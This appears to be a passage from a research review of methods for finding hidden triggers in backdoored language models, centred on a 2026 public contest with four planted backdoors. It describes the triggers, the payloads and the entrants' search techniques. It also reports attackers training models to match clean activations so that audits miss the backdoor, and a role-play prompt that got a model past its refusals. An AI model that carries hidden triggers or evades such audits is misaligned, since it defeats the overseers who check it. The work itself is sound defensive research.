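Both types of autoencoder detected the trigger perfectly at layer 15, but only one gave much control over the output. Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network also detected triggers reliably, but they rarely changed the output's language.

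A trigger search doesn't need features that control the model's behaviour, so features that only detect the trigger could still add useful activation distance. But some of these features may only recognise the Latin words. Antoun and colleagues compared different prompts within one model. A clean reference R might recognise the words just as well, in which case subtracting its activations would remove the signal.

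Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger's signal to the last prompt position at layers 3 to 7 of 32. According to Antoun and colleagues' summary of that work, the feed-forward network in the final layer then converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens. An activation comparison could therefore detect the trigger from about layer 8, long before French dominates the output scores.

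The trigger also reuses components that the model already uses to choose a language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was 0.18 to 0.43, which for two lists of ten would mean three to six heads in common. An auditor who looked only for unfamiliar components could miss such a backdoor. Comparing B with R on the same prompt should still work, because the Latin phrase should not activate R's components for writing French.

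### Models trained to match clean activations

An attacker who expects an activation comparison can train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. Hughes and colleagues did this on untriggered prompts, and the results depended on the payload. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and activated on about 3% of untriggered ones, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time, compared with 39% for similar models trained without this constraint. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the training destroyed their backdoors and much of their general ability.

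Matching on clean prompts does not force B and R to agree when the trigger is present. It could even make the trigger easier to find by reducing the harmless differences between them. Hughes and colleagues did not compare activations on triggered prompts, so they did not test this.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried a more targeted version on their Harry Potter backdoor, penalising activation differences on near-misses. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and ordinary Harry Potter questions ranked first among the 518 groups. The mildest penalty moved those questions down to ninth, but the backdoor then worked only 43% of the time. A stronger penalty that also covered ordinary prompts moved them to 86th and cut the backdoor's success rate to 13%. The penalties therefore made the questions rank lower only by making the backdoor fail more than half the time. Haselhorst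 and colleagues tested only this one trigger and describe the analysis as preliminary.

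## A public contest with unknown triggers: the Jane Street models of 2026

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest to find the triggers of four backdoored language models. Entrants knew neither the triggers nor the payloads, so their task was closer to a real audit than most of the experiments above. Several entrants compared the models with clean versions.

### The models and the official answers

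The warm-up model has 7 billion parameters and fits on a single GPU. Jane Street did not name its clean version, but entrants worked out that it was the public model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other three are versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run at home. Entrants could download all the weights, and an online service returned answers and activations from the three large models. The service had a daily limit per user, and one entrant reported waiting five or six minutes for a reply.

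Jane Street announced the winners on May 12. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarise the firm's answers.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "." and "O" | Works through the cells and prints the next board | 3 |
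| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

About 100 people entered. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.

Only a few entrants wrote accounts that bear on the choice of objective. They did so voluntarily and used different software and budgets, so one person's failure with a method is weak evidence against it. The contest also provides little evidence about delayed payloads, because both disclosed payloads can begin at the first token. In saladino93's example, the warm-up model starts on the golden ratio at once, and model 1 begins analysing a board immediately.

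### Scanning single tokens

zxsimon entered with a friend, and their attempt on the warm-up model involved several of the objectives. They began by ranking input tokens by the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. They used the top tokens as seeds for longer candidate triggers, following the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but none of the candidates produced unusual behaviour.

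A similar scan of activations also failed, because no token stood out. In *Warmup task*, fremko ran every token in the vocabulary through both models and measured how much their activations diverged in the feed-forward layers, the only part of the network that Jane Street had changed.

fremko then tested the scan on a known backdoor by fine-tuning another copy of the Qwen model with three triggers. Two were single emoji, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a nonsense phrase of 11 tokens. Its tokens had an average divergence of 0.91, compared with a median of 0.87 for the whole vocabulary, so the scan could not distinguish them from noise. fremko concluded that the warm-up trigger was also a sequence of several tokens, which the official answer confirmed.

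Even in the emoji result, the top 0.3% of Qwen2.5's roughly 152,000 tokens still contains about 450, and an auditor would have to generate answers to find out which of them matter.

### Finding the golden ratio

zxsimon's team made progress when they stopped searching for the trigger and looked for the payload. They first exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning by changing the weights:

W(α) = W_R + α × (W_B − W_R).

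W_R and W_B are the weights of the reference and suspect models. Setting α to 0 gives R, setting it to 1 gives B, and higher values move further in the same direction. This weight amplification resembles the logit-diff amplification of Reichherzer and colleagues, but it changes the model's weights instead of its output probabilities. The amplified model wrote out the golden ratio when the team gave it an empty prompt.

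The result depends on α. In fremko's discussion thread, one entrant found that the model's output identified it as Claude, Anthropic's assistant, at α = 2 and degenerated into repeated digits of the golden ratio at α = 5. Another entrant got the golden ratio correct to 16 digits at α = 3, but only to four at α = 5. saladino93 got gibberish at α = 10.

The team then checked the payload with a beam search, which builds a text token by token, keeping several of the best partial texts at each step.

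1. Give both models the same nearly empty prompt and request their most likely next tokens, with log-probabilities.
2. Score each token by its log-probability under B minus its log-probability under R. The team also tried a weighted version of this difference.
3. Add the score to the running total for the text, and keep the texts with the highest totals.
4. Repeat for about 100 tokens.

Several of the best texts contained the golden ratio. With the unweighted score, the running total is the payload gap for the text so far, so the search maximises that gap over possible answers to a fixed prompt. The search takes little compute. Keeping ten texts for 100 tokens means processing about 2,000 tokens across the two models, the same as scoring 20 candidate triggers with next-token KL. But it relies on the payload leaking without the trigger. The team also already knew what to look for, so the beam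 search only confirmed the payload.

### From the payload to working triggers

Once the team had a payload, they ran GCG to find inputs that made the model write "one point six one eight zero three three nine". The search maximised the payload's probability under B alone. The table shows the best string at each length. The last column is calculated assuming that the loss is an average over nine tokens, one per word.

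| Tokens in the string | Loss | String | Produces the payload | Implied probability of the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | "_PI" | No | 16% |
| 2 | 0.041 | "(pi extraordinarily" | Yes | 69% |
| 3 | 0.015 | "Pi _one" | Yes | 87% |
| 5 | 0.005 | "pi […] Micro trillion digit" | Yes | 96% |
| 8 | 0.002 | "@ pi memory after million positions {"" | Yes | 98% |

The search started from random tokens, yet every string contains "pi", so the team had the right subject before Jane Street published the answer. A longer string gives the search more ways to raise the payload's probability, so the falling loss does not show how long the real trigger is.

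The strings worked when sent as the whole message but were less reliable when placed before a question, such as one about the capital of France. The team therefore repeated the search with several questions attached and tested the results on questions that the search had not used. Two of the resulting strings worked on these new questions, and both mixed Chinese text with words related to pi or digits.

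The official trigger may be less effective than these strings. In Jane Street's thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant replying to ricsonc tried six versions of pi with 10 to 15 decimal places. The model wrote the golden ratio in 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers, and in none when it picked the most likely token at each step. Other prompts set off the payload reliably, including one that was about filling in blanks and did not mention pi. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often set it off.

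If 8 in 1,200 is close to the true rate, the official trigger has a loss of about 0.56 on the same nine tokens, which is higher than the loss for the "_PI" string that failed. A search for the payload would therefore move away from the official trigger, as happened in the 2023 competition that Straznickas and colleagues describe.

Summed divergence would also work poorly on a payload this rare. Sixteen sampled continuations would miss it 90% of the time, and the auditor would need about 450 for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even if R wrote the golden ratio only once in a million answers, the difference in rates would add 0.05 nats to the score, far below the decoy's 0.83 in the invented example. A broader trigger is easier for the auditor to find, and any of the reliable strings would have been enough to expose the backdoor.

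### The same methods on the large models

The beam search was less useful on the large models. It produced encyclopedic or narrative text in Hebrew for model 1, Korean for model 2 and German for model 3, along with messages such as "No results". GCG often failed to converge when the team used some of these outputs as targets. Amplifying all the changed weights gave much the same text.

Small harmless differences add up over 100 tokens, just as they do when divergence is summed over a long window. If B is only 10% more likely than R to write each token of a Korean article, the log-probability difference totals 9.5 nats.

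When the team then amplified only some of the changed matrices, model 3 began repeating words, and "REF" dominated 40% of its outputs. The unamplified model also looped when the team prompted it with related words, in several cases repeating one token 2,048 times, the maximum length. The team guessed that endless repetition was the payload. The same procedure suggested "ODE" as the repeated word for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2.

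To search for triggers, the team built software that could run GCG on a 671-billion-parameter model in under an hour. Each run took 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step and four test questions, for a total of 153,600 scored prompts. The target was at first 100 repetitions of a word, but as with other long targets, a low average loss did not reliably lead to the payload. The team shortened the target to 10–20 tokens, and the model then continued the loop by itself. With 50-token prompts, a 15-token target would also reduce the tokens processed per run from 23 million to 10 million.

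These searches produced strings that set off the loops, but the strings were mostly unreadable mixtures of code, punctuation and Chinese. The team noted that the warm-up model's strings, by contrast, had a clear theme.

### Wrong answers that passed their controls

The official payload for model 1 is unrelated to "ODE", yet the team had run sensible controls, meaning comparisons that should fail if the result is an accident.

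They searched for each model's payload on the other models and got clearly worse losses. They also searched on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable triggers. They then compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary fine-tune, with its base model and found no coherent payload.

The first two controls show that the repetition of "ODE" is specific to model 1, but not that Jane Street planted it. The team chose "ODE" because an amplified version of model 1 produced it, so it was likely to be easier to trigger there than in another model. Any fine-tuning can leave such a quirk. The Qwen control addresses this possibility, but it uses only one, much smaller model, and that model's fine-tuning may not leave the same quirks as changes to DeepSeek-V3's attention matrices.

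A harmless fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3 that changed the same matrices would have been a better control. If amplifying it also produced a repeated word, and GCG could find strings that set off the repetition, the team would have had reason to doubt its "ODE" result. Making such a model is expensive, but the team could have replaced words in the strings it had already found. The string for model 1 contains "ODE", and the one for model 2 contains "Secret" three times. Replacing those words with an unrelated one would have shown whether the models were repeating part of their input. saladino93 saw model 3 answer "banana" with a stream of bananas and fall into loops on "(.cow.)" and "(.King.)", so its loops did not depend on "REF".

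zxsimon did express doubts, writing before the answers came out that the evidence for "ODE" and "Secret" was weaker than for "REF" and that the payloads might be wrong.

Kruger searched for tokens whose activations changed direction unusually sharply between two adjacent layers, and reached a wrong answer for the warm-up model. When Kruger put these tokens into the model's prompt, the model produced the phrase "The Dormant One". The search compared two layers of the same model, so its failure is not evidence against measuring the distance between B and R.

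Kruger tested the phrase on model 3 by telling the model it was The Dormant One. The model adopted a theatrical character and agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it normally refused to do. "The Watcher", "The Ancient" and several similar names had the same effect. After the official answers appeared, Kruger withdrew all the claimed solutions and attributed the behaviour to role-play, which models trained to follow instructions often go along with.

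Running the same prompts on the clean Qwen model and on DeepSeek-V3 would probably have caught this mistake. If a clean model also gives the same response, the payload gap is close to zero. Kruger knew that DeepSeek-V3 wrote certain attack code without any trigger, and discounted that behaviour for model 1, but still treated the "I hate you" test as proof.

For model 1, Kruger claimed that the trigger was "Current date: October 2025". The model again agreed to the "I hate you" request under this instruction, but not under twelve alternatives, which included other months, other years and a bare year. This is weak evidence that the effect was specific to that date, because if one harmless instruction in ten made the model comply, all twelve would still fail 28% of the time. Kruger had also recorded more than 5,000 probes across the models, which made a chance result more likely. A better control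 would have measured how often a few hundred unrelated instructions changed the answer, then repeated the October test with new samples.

The same weakness affects another claim about model 1. tushardahiya's *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, the original version of *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, describes asking the model to write a function that checks a user's password. Model 1 normally compared hashed (scrambled) passwords, which is safer than storing them as plain text. After the system instruction "Current year: 2025." it compared plain text instead. The effect survived reruns, but it disappeared when tushardahiya removed the colon or moved the sentence into the user's message.

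The instructions "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." had the same effect, though, while "Current year: 2026." did not. The model was probably close to evenly split between the two kinds of code, so small changes to the prompt could tip it either way. Such prompts resemble the border inputs of Chauvin and colleagues. Controls that change one detail of the prompt can't rule out this explanation, because when a model is evenly split, some details will change its output and others won't. Estimating the rate of unsafe code from many samples, on both model 1 and DeepSeek-V3, would have been more informative.

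tushardahiya did avoid one false claim by testing a candidate for model 2 on model 1. The candidate was a request for a poem inside a fake software command. It produced the same odd format in both models, so it could not be a trigger unique to model 2.

Comparing against a clean reference doesn't eliminate every false positive. In fremko's thread, an entrant greeted both versions of the small model with "Hello Claude". The clean version replied that it was Qwen, while the warm-up model replied that it was Claude. This is a real difference between B and R, so next-token KL, summed divergence and a payload gap on "I'm Claude" could all give it a high score. Jane Street later described similar behaviour in the large models as well documented and unrelated to the backdoors. fremko had guessed that the behaviour came from fine-tuning on text that Claude wrote. A harmless fine-tune on similar text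 would have shown whether that was enough to cause it.

### Why weights gave away model 1

saladino93 spent weeks on prompts and activations without solving any of the large models, then found model 1's backdoor on the last day by analysing its weights. The method starts from the difference ΔW between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in DeepSeek-V3. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this difference as a sum of simple parts:

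ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying the weight change by an activation h gives σ₁ (v₁ · h) u₁ plus smaller terms, so the change most affects activations that point along v₁. In early layers, activations still resemble the vectors that represent the input tokens, so an auditor can rank the vocabulary by how closely each token's vector matches v₁ and treat the top tokens as clues to the trigger.

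In layers 3 to 5 of model 1, many of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". saladino93 gave them to Google's Gemini model, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds of testing. When the prompt was a three-by-three board, model 1 listed each cell with its number of living neighbours and its next state, then printed the new board. Both of saladino93's examples are correct.

The controls were stronger than those for the wrong answers because they tested a specific prediction. A different board also worked, but one drawn with "X" did not, and model 2 described the original board as a pattern of letters. Correctly computing the next board in a fixed notation is also much harder to dismiss as an accident than agreeing to an odd request.

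Even with a good objective, finding the board by searching over inputs would have been difficult. Given the board, model 1 starts its answer with the label of the first cell, while model 2 starts with an ordinary remark. If DeepSeek-V3 responds like model 2, the next-token KL between it and model 1 would be high. But model 1 stopped playing when saladino93 put "Solve this:" in front of the grid, so a search that places every candidate inside an ordinary question could test the correct board and give it a low score. Starting from random tokens, GCG might also get little reward for strings that only partly resemble a board.

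Analysing the weights avoids this problem because ΔW contains the change whether or not the auditor has a prompt that activates it. But the top tokens are hard to interpret. Three entrants applied SVD to model 1 and followed different clues.

| Entrant | Layers with the reported clues | Clues |
|---|---|---|
| saladino93 | 3–5 | "O", ".O" |
| zxsimon | 36–59 | Renewable energy, climate |
| Kruger | Mainly 6 | "October" and several surnames |

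Kruger's list also contained many "." and "O" tokens, which Kruger discarded as noise because they are common in ordinary text. Comparing the list with the top tokens from a harmless fine-tune, as Khilar did, would have been a safer way to decide which tokens to ignore. Jane Street confirmed that SVD was one of the three approaches that solved model 1.

The weights also helped make activations useful. saladino93 measured how far model 1's activations pointed along the SVD directions, and the result supported the Game of Life explanation, but the same measurement did not work well on the warm-up model. Ordinary comparisons of activations between the large models had shown little except that models 1 and 2 resembled each other more than either resembled model 3.

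It is less clear that weight amplification would have solved model 1. Kruger believes it would have revealed the Game of Life without any guess about the trigger, but zxsimon's team amplified model 1 and reported foreign-language text and "ODE". saladino93 suggests amplification may suit the warm-up model better because Jane Street changed its feed-forward layers, whereas the changes to the large models affect attention. By contrast, SVD worked on model 1 but gave mostly meaningless tokens on the warm-up model.

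The weights alone were also not enough to identify the triggers for models 2 and 3. zxsimon found words about mathematical proofs in model 2, while Kruger found "Edward" and "Earth" and built a false trigger from them. Jane Street has not disclosed the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether these words included the right clues or the methods missed them.
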